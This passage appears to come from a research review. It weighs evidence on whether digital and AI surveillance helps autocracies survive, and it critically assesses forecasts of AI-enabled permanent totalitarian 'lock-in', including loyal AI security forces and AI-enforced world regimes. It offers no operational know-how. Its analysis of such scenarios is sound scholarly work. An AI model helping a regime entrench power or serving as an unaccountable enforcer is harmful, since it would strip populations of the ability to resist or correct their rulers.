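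| Yearly chance of collapse, comparing a regime with itself over time | Close to zero | 3.7% |

The results on protest are the stronger ones because they hold within the same regime over time and agree with the Chinese evidence. In Cambodia, for example, thousands protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government also used force against the protesters, so the decline can't be credited to digital tools alone. Frantz and colleagues found that autocracies in general tortured and killed more people after they increased digital repression. Software that identifies opponents seems to make violence easier to direct, so rulers don't use it as a substitute for violence.

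The evidence on whether surveillance helps regimes survive is weak. Across regimes, one extra unit of digital repression is associated with a yearly risk of collapse of about 2.4% instead of 3.7%. But the difference was not statistically significant in two other standard models, and regimes that increased their digital repression did not measurably reduce their risk. The study covered only 41 collapses, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

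Secure governments can also better afford surveillance technology, and they would have it even if it did nothing to keep them in power. Saudi Arabia's monarchy has one of the highest scores, but it also has oil money to spend on keeping its citizens content. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income per head and technical capacity, which deals with part of this problem, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a ruler secure. The political science that Sania and colleagues review attributes the long survival of authoritarian regimes to a mixture of methods, including manipulated information, a façade of legality and targeted intimidation. A government that is good at one of these is probably good at others.

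There is also an opposite bias. Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest, and if threatened rulers elsewhere do the same, the technology will seem less useful than it is. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

Frantz and colleagues' ranking of 89 regimes by average digital repression can mislead, since some regimes scored low partly because they fell early. Fifteen of the 20 lowest-scoring regimes had fallen by 2017, compared with three of the 20 highest-scoring. But six of those fifteen fell in 2000, when social media hardly existed and governments had little to censor.

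The typical dictatorship governed for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has governed for almost 25 years since then. Frantz and colleagues suggest that digital repression has played a role. But the increase may have other causes, because many of the regimes now in power are decades older than the internet, and the average age of regimes rises whenever few new ones begin.

More recent work has improved the data but done less to settle the question. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) provides scores for 2005 to 2024, which would let researchers add seven more years of regime collapses. *How authoritarianism transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, reports Xu Xu's finding that digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression and makes it cheaper for a dictator to buy support. The review also calls for more comparative studies.

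### The spread of the tools

In a 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries, and liberal democracies were more likely to use it than closed autocracies were. A government can buy the technology to catch thieves or manage traffic, so the number of countries that use it does not measure repression.

Beraja and colleagues used the report's 1,300 sources, along with company announcements and news reports, to identify 176 export deals by Chinese facial recognition companies. In a separate paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), they found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import this technology from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in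 the quality of the buyers' institutions, but this does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a ruler who is already weakening the courts also has reasons to buy cameras.

Buying surveillance technology is much easier than building a secret police force. Frantz and colleagues point out that a ruler can import the software and train a small group of officials, sometimes at seminars that China sponsors, instead of recruiting thousands of loyal agents. Global Voices reports that Chinese companies take part in eleven "smart city" projects in the United Arab Emirates, seven in Saudi Arabia and five in Turkey. Iran has bought surveillance equipment from China and facial recognition from Russia. Russia itself depends on China, which manufactured up to 80% of the cameras used in Russia in 2024, many of them sold under Russian brands.

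Foreign money can also pay for the networks that rulers monitor. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg argue in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age* that investment from other autocracies lets a dictator provide internet access and still use it for repression.

A ruler who has surveillance technology will not necessarily use it as China does. Daminov, a political scientist who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less developed ones use far more of it. Democracies sometimes adopt the practices too, according to *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that compares countries over time. The spread of surveillance is well documented, but it is therefore poor evidence that the number of secure dictatorships is growing.

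### Regimes that fell anyway

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens, according to a figure Frantz and colleagues cite, but the government still fell in 1989. In a Foreign Affairs essay excerpted by CNAS (2020), the think tank where Kendall-Taylor works, the same three researchers wrote that new technologies "in many ways rival, if not improve on, the Stasi's tactics". Even if they are right, the Stasi's record shows that knowing a great deal about the population may not be enough to keep a regime in power.

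Tunisia had the third-highest digital repression score of the 89 regimes, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan. Protesters overthrew its president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in January 2011. Egypt's regime, also among the 20 highest scorers, fell to protests a few weeks later. Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq, another of the 20, had fallen to a foreign invasion in 2003.

At least three more of the 20 regimes have fallen since the period the study covers. In 2019 the Sudanese army removed Omar al-Bashir after months of protest. In 2024 Bangladesh's government cut off the internet during student protests, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled within weeks. That December, rebels took Damascus and ended the Assad family's rule in Syria after more than 50 years.

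These cases show that heavy digital repression doesn't guarantee a regime's survival. But none of these governments had a system like Xinjiang's, and Tunisia in 2011 relied on filtering and monitoring the internet. The regimes with the most advanced surveillance, above all China's, have had it for only about a decade. They have survived so far, but most had already lasted decades without it.

### Why decades of data cannot settle centuries

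The table counts the years in which four totalitarian parties or movements held power, including periods when their rule was milder.

| Regime | Years in power | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | 1975–1979 | 4 years | Vietnamese invasion |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 12 years | Defeat in war |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 74 years | Reform, then collapse |
| North Korea | Since 1948 | 78 years | Still in power |

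The Soviet Union's figure would be 36 years if counted only up to Stalin's death. 80,000 Hours concludes that no one has kept an oppressive regime unchanged for more than a century or so. Ordinary autocracies can last much longer. Frantz and colleagues date Oman's ruling dynasty to 1741, long before electronic surveillance, but the monarchy has changed too much over 285 years to be an example of lock-in.

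The average risk of collapse gives a rough idea of how much longer the documented effects could keep a regime in power. If that risk is the same every year, the chances of survival are as follows.

| Yearly risk of collapse | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7%, the average for autocracies | 69% | 15% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 2.4%, with one unit more digital repression | 78% | 30% | 9% | Practically zero |
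| 0.07% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 50% |

If Frantz and colleagues' more favourable estimate is right, digital repression doubles a regime's chance of lasting 50 years, which would matter a great deal to the people living under it. But to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of losing power about one-fiftieth of the average. The table probably understates long-established regimes' chances of survival, since their risk may fall as they age. Even so, no study has found a technology that reduces the risk by anything close to a factor of 50.

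Existing data could not confirm a yearly collapse risk below 0.07%, even if some regime had achieved it. If no collapse occurs in n years of rule, statisticians can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. Confirming a risk below 0.07% would therefore take about 4,300 years of rule without a collapse, such as 50 similar regimes that each lasted 86 years. Frantz and colleagues' study covers roughly 1,100 years of rule, with 41 collapses.

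The North Korean regime's 78-year survival shows only that its yearly risk of losing power is probably below 3.8%, about the average for all autocracies. Among 100 regimes with that risk, about four or five would last 78 years by luck. North Korea may well be far more secure than the average autocracy, since its government controls information and movement more tightly than almost any other, but its long survival alone does not prove it.

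The future may also differ from the period these studies cover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Rulers might then obtain tools far more powerful than any in the 2001–2017 data, but they would also have to survive a century's worth of new weapons, ideas and economic upheaval in that time. The lifespans of past regimes are a poor guide to whether they could.

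## How far documented surveillance supports the lock-in forecast

Every forecast depends on something staying the same. Someone who predicts that Moscow's police will use the metro cameras against the next anti-war protest assumes that the cameras, the police and the government's aims won't change much before then, which is a safe assumption if the protest is next month. Someone who predicts permanent totalitarian rule has to assume far more. Philosophers of technology have disagreed for about two decades over when such forecasts deserve attention.

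### The "if and then" objection

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized a habit he saw in debates about nanotechnology. A writer raises a possibility, such as machines that read thoughts, and moves straight to a problem that seems to need solving now, such as how to protect the privacy of thoughts. Readers then forget the "if" and debate the consequences of a machine that nobody knows how to build. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which he considered a scarce resource.

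Nordmann also showed how a real trend can mislead. In 2002, paralysed patients could use brain signals to send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the patients were spelling out words by concentrating. Getting faster at that does not lead to a machine that transmits thoughts, so the workshop had used a trend in one ability to predict a different one.

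Face-matching software can become more accurate without getting closer to revealing who secretly opposes the government.

Nordmann accepted some forecasts, and he approved of how people had approached global warming. They checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and the forecast didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough or a machine with new abilities. He also suggested that a practical sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that someone is already funding research based on it. By this standard, AI that monitors minority languages is a fair subject, since Chinese state-backed laboratories are developing it. So is AGI, because companies are openly spending money to try to build it, but no known project aims at a world government run by AI.

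Part of Nordmann's essay is less convincing now than when he wrote it. Nick Bostrom had argued in 2006 that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines. Nordmann accused him of reversing the burden of proof, much as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution. Nordmann was right that a possibility doesn't deserve attention merely because nobody can rule it out. But the evidence that machines might match people at most tasks is far stronger now, and people who dismiss whatever looks incredible today will sometimes dismiss a forecast that turns out to be right.

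The objection is also weaker against writers who treat the forecast as hypothetical. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives its forecast a probability below 1%. Armin Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, argued that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, although he did not think it could count as applied ethics. Finnveden and colleagues largely meet this condition. They claim that lock-in is feasible, not likely, and they discuss AI that well-funded developers could reasonably build, which is a stricter standard than what is conceivable.

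### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar defended a limited kind of forecasting in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. He asks what would follow if AI systems gained a particular ability, and which of their features would make good or bad outcomes more likely, without trying to predict how the world as a whole will turn out. He would avoid a claim such as "AI will destroy democracy", but his approach allows a claim such as "if software could read every message in a country, the police would need fewer officers to find critics". The second claim could be true even if no police force ever used such software.

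Lazar thinks many earlier predictions failed because the people making them considered only the technology. Some early writers about the internet expected it to trap people in echo chambers, and when chatbots arrived, some people expected fake content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. The outcomes were more complicated because laws, habits and human choices also mattered.

A conditional claim is of little use if its condition is too far-fetched, so Lazar adds a boundary that he calls the technological horizon. It contains the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they now know about AI and society. He considers plausible extensions of existing systems, in a world with roughly the present institutions. A forecaster who changes both the technology and the society has to invent a whole world with few constraints. Lazar also has a practical reason, which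 is that people can influence a system that developers are already working on, for instance by changing its design, but can influence a purely hypothetical one only by stopping AI research altogether.

He then asks whether transformative AI lies inside the horizon. By this he means AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate. His answer depends on two questions:

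1. Will transformative AI come from systems relevantly similar to today's?
2. Will the rest of the world look more or less as it does now when transformative AI arrives?

Lazar answers yes to both, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. He sees a real chance that transformative AI will arrive within a decade. He expects today's leading AI companies to build it, and he expects its design to resemble current systems about as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, resembles OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

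His comparison also shows that a similar design is of limited help in forecasting a system's abilities, though it does make the system easier to study and influence. Lazar recalls that many people once thought real command of language would require AGI. Many engineers who knew how GPT-2 worked still failed to foresee what its successors would do.

The question about the rest of the world is too narrow for a lock-in forecast because it concerns only the moment when transformative AI arrives. A regime that lasted for centuries would exist mostly after such AI had changed the world.

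### A Xinjiang-type system in another country

Another autocracy could copy the Xinjiang platform without any progress in AI or any change in the rest of the world. It would use the same technology: number-plate cameras, identity cards, phone checks and simple rules for alerting an officer. The parts are also for sale, since Chinese companies already export facial recognition.

A surveillance system's effect depends on the government that runs it. Sania and colleagues write that AI does not originate authoritarian practices, though it can extend their reach and reduce their cost. In Xinjiang the authorities also sent 200,000 officials into people's homes, about one for every 55 of the region's nearly 11 million Uyghurs. At that ratio, a country of 50 million would need about 900,000 officials. It would also need reliable records linked to each person's identity number, places to hold detainees,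 and courts that did not interfere. A ruler who bought the cameras but lacked the officials would have something more like the Moscow metro, where police can stop known activists at the gates but learn little about what other passengers say at home.

A ruler who treated most of the population as China treated the Uyghurs might meet far more resistance. Sania and colleagues cite research suggesting that excluding groups can put a regime at risk of mass opposition, a danger that rulers can reduce by sharing power with elites.

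This forecast has the best support of the three considered here. Legislators deciding whether to restrict exports of such systems don't need to wait for another case like Xinjiang to conclude that people would be harmed. The case for expecting the buyer's regime to last longer is much weaker, as the comparisons between dictatorships showed.

### Language models that read everyone's messages

In the second forecast, an existing government and its police adopt new software. The models would resemble those already on sale, some of which Chinese police forces say they have connected to their systems. Deployment could be fast because companies can deliver a new model through a software update, as Lazar points out. But he also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a technology often takes much longer to move from the laboratory into everyday products.

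Reading the messages would probably not cost much. Suppose that 50 million people each write and speak 5,000 words a day, and that a model can process a million words for one dollar. The government would pay $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. Even if the real price were ten times higher, many governments of countries that size could afford it.

Reading the messages is harder. End-to-end encryption hides them from the company that runs the network, so police would have to ban the apps that use it or take control of the phones. Authorities in Xinjiang did some of both by treating WhatsApp use as suspicious and forcing residents of Urumqi to install a monitoring app.

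A forecaster could also make the mistake Nordmann found in the workshop minutes and treat progress in reading messages as progress in detecting opposition. A model that reads every message can quickly find everyone who discussed a particular march. Picking out the few who will organise the next one is a different task, and it is hard because organisers are rare and people censor themselves. They would censor themselves more once they knew about the software, so the forecaster can't assume their behaviour would stay the same.

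This forecast still falls within Lazar's horizon. The evidence supports the claim that language models would make it much cheaper to search for known opponents and their contacts, but not that the models would reveal everyone who disagrees with the government.

### A world regime that never ends

The forecast of a permanent world regime requires cheap AGI, a way to keep it loyal, and one institution that dominates every economy and army, so very little would stay the same. The ambition for permanence is familiar, though. Finnveden and colleagues mention the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and built monuments meant to last forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

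The answer to the question about technology might still be yes, since AGI could develop out of present models, but the answer to the question about the world is yes only for the day when AGI arrives. Finnveden and colleagues address this problem by suggesting that a secure regime could itself keep the world the same by halting technological progress and philosophy. Its first century would then be a good guide to its thousandth, which would make its survival easier to predict once the regime existed.

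Nobody can predict nearly as well how it would come to exist. When forecasters look beyond the arrival of transformative AI, Lazar prefers that they explain how it would change the present society into a new one, which he calls a transition function. He thinks this is better justified than simply imagining what society might look like ten years later, although it is still risky. *AI-Enabled Coups* comes close to such an explanation for a single country. For the whole world, Finnveden and colleagues offer two sketches:

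- Rival powers might agree on a compromise and build AI systems to enforce it, which would solve the problem that neither side trusts the other to keep its promises.
- A regime might begin by making itself secure for a few decades, use that time to secure itself for a few centuries, and continue in the same way.

The regime that secures itself gradually is the more relevant of these to present surveillance, because its first few decades are the period on which researchers have some evidence. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that the absence of a world government so far tells us little, because one has only recently become technically possible. That is a fair reply to the claim that history rules out a world government, but it is not evidence that one will form.

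### The lock-in argument, link by link

A regime would have to do at least five things to last indefinitely. The table compares what researchers have observed about each with what would have to be true for the forecast to hold.

| What the regime must do | Evidence so far | What permanence would require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the population | Police in Xinjiang and Moscow track known people and flag ordinary conduct | Detecting any serious threat before it grows | Observed, for tracking people |
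| Suppress protest | Chinese prefectures with more police facial recognition had less unrest, and autocracies with more digital repression had fewer protests | No uprising ever succeeds | Partly supported |
| Keep the security forces obedient | Human officers usually obey and sometimes refuse | Forces that never refuse, probably AI | Assumed |
| Survive succession | New leaders have softened or ended totalitarian rule | Leaders, or AI systems, whose aims never change | Assumed |
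| Defeat foreign rivals | Invasion ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge | One power that no other can challenge | Assumed |

Existing kinds of surveillance might provide enough monitoring if Finnveden and colleagues are right that a dominant regime would mainly need to stop people from building weapons or rival powers. A totalitarian ruler who also wanted to control what people think would need much more than anyone has observed.

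The evidence on protest supports a modest effect over a few years. Suppose that a dangerous uprising occurs once every 20 years and succeeds one time in five. The regime would then last about a century on average. If surveillance prevented a quarter of these uprisings, as the Chinese study might suggest, the average would rise to about 133 years. The extra 33 years would be terrible for the people who lived through them, but the regime would still fall far short of lasting a thousand years. The calculation assumes that software that reduces local demonstrations has the same effect on a national revolt, which nobody has tested.

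Officials in Xinjiang rarely overruled the surveillance platform's flags, so a ruler might not need robots to carry out mass detention. But according to one official, monitoring the officers did not make them reliable. The lock-in argument relies on AI to replace such staff, and no government has yet tried to replace an army or a police force with AI.

Surveillance has almost no bearing on succession. A new leader inherits the cameras and can use them for different aims. Stalin's secret police did not stop Khrushchev from softening the regime.

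Domestic surveillance does little against foreign rivals either. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. They also cite Japan, which had almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but whose government began to rearm when an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that wanted to keep its society from changing would have to prevent visits like this one as well as invasions.

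All five links have to hold. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance that all five would hold is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Proof that monitoring works perfectly would raise this only to 41%, because the other four links would be as doubtful as before. But the links depend on one another. Loyal AI would make both obedience and succession much easier to secure, and it might help against foreign rivals too. Research on whether AI systems stay loyal to their makers could therefore change the forecast far more than another study of cameras.

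### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that present harms could accumulate and interact, weakening society until a further shock caused a collapse from which it could not recover. She contrasts this with the usual view, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. She compares the gradual process to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total is dangerous.

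Her illustration is set in 2040. AI assistants manipulate their users, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance is one part of the story. A government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. People who only suspect they are being watched become careful about what they say.

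The evidence supports parts of this loop. Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest, but unrest then increased less where they had more of it, so the loop weakened. In democracies, resistance has sometimes reduced surveillance, as when Amsterdam ended SlimmeCheck and Austin ended its contract with Flock. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries of this kind. She is less convincing when she names China's social credit system as an early warning, because the national score that made it famous does not exist. She also doesn't explain how to identify the critical threshold, so researchers can't yet use her account to tell whether a country is close to it.

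The catastrophe she describes is nearly the opposite of lock-in. Her society collapses because its institutions have become fragile, whereas a permanent regime would need unbreakable ones. Years of surveillance could still help a dictator take power by gradually weakening courts, newspapers and elections, and the takeover might come before anyone noticed a turning point. This connects the harms that ethics scholars document to the fears of safety researchers, but only by suggesting how such a regime might begin. It adds no evidence on succession or foreign rivals.

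### The charge of hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and presents them as a threat. *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in the German design school journal UMBAU, explains that Vinsel's examples include Shoshana Zuboff, known for her work on surveillance capitalism, because she often repeats marketing claims uncritically. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to warnings of extinction. Someone who follows this reasoning can dismiss warnings of both a total surveillance society and a permanent AI regime as repetitions of company hype.

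Vinsel is not suspicious of claims about harm that has already happened. In a 2024 essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he criticised progressive academics who denounce the injustices of technology but study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. If researchers followed his argument, they would spend more time on Detroit's photo line-ups than on hypothetical mind-reading software.

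His warning is useful because vendors and police gain when people believe that surveillance works. Both PredPol's forecasts and the Xinjiang platform looked less impressive after outsiders examined them. A forecaster who starts from the sales material will overestimate the danger.

A charge of hype is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may turn out to be true. The study of Chinese protests used procurement records and news reports instead of company brochures, and it found an effect. Lazar similarly argues that shouting "hype" does not refute the progress AI has made. He also says that conditional forecasts cannot plausibly contribute to hype, but this is too confident, because readers can overlook the condition even when the author states it.

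### Charges of inconsistency

Critics can consistently warn about AI surveillance while dismissing other AI risks as science fiction. The UMBAU essay, for example, calls ChatGPT a text generator that has no idea what it is doing, and says the real dangers of AI include surveillance and data theft. Crude rules were enough to send people to camps in Xinjiang, so police can do great harm with AI even if it is unintelligent. But the same critic would be inconsistent in predicting that language models will soon expose every hidden dissenter, because that requires abilities the critic says they lack.

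Richards and colleagues avoid this problem because they forecast only the near term, so they could accept the first two forecasts above and reject the permanent regime. They also compare warnings of AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because eternal damnation would be infinitely bad. An infinite penalty outweighs all ordinary concerns at any probability above zero. The comparison would apply to a writer who treated eternal tyranny as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply well to an estimate of about one in 330 for the next century, however rough, since people routinely insure against less likely disasters.

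Limiting forecasts to the near term is risky, however, because if a regime can become irreversible, it may be too late to act by the time the danger is documented. The limits on police data that many critics already want would help whether or not a regime can become irreversible. Refusing to discuss loyal AI armies until one exists would not help in either case.

Some writers on lock-in are open to the opposite criticism, that they use present surveillance to support steps it has no bearing on. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research on deployed systems as evidence for some of the mechanisms behind lock-in. That research is reasonable evidence for monitoring and the suppression of protest, but not for the other steps. Amodei points to China's surveillance state when he explains why he fears China most. China's record is good evidence of what its government is willing to do, but Xinjiang also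 shows that repression still takes many people. Lock-in theorists expect AI to replace those people, and the Xinjiang files contain no sign that it had.

This criticism mostly does not apply to Finnveden and colleagues. Their argument rests on digital storage, AI alignment and the power of an institution that already dominates the world. It would be almost as strong if police had never used surveillance cameras, so the evidence from Xinjiang and Moscow does little to strengthen it.
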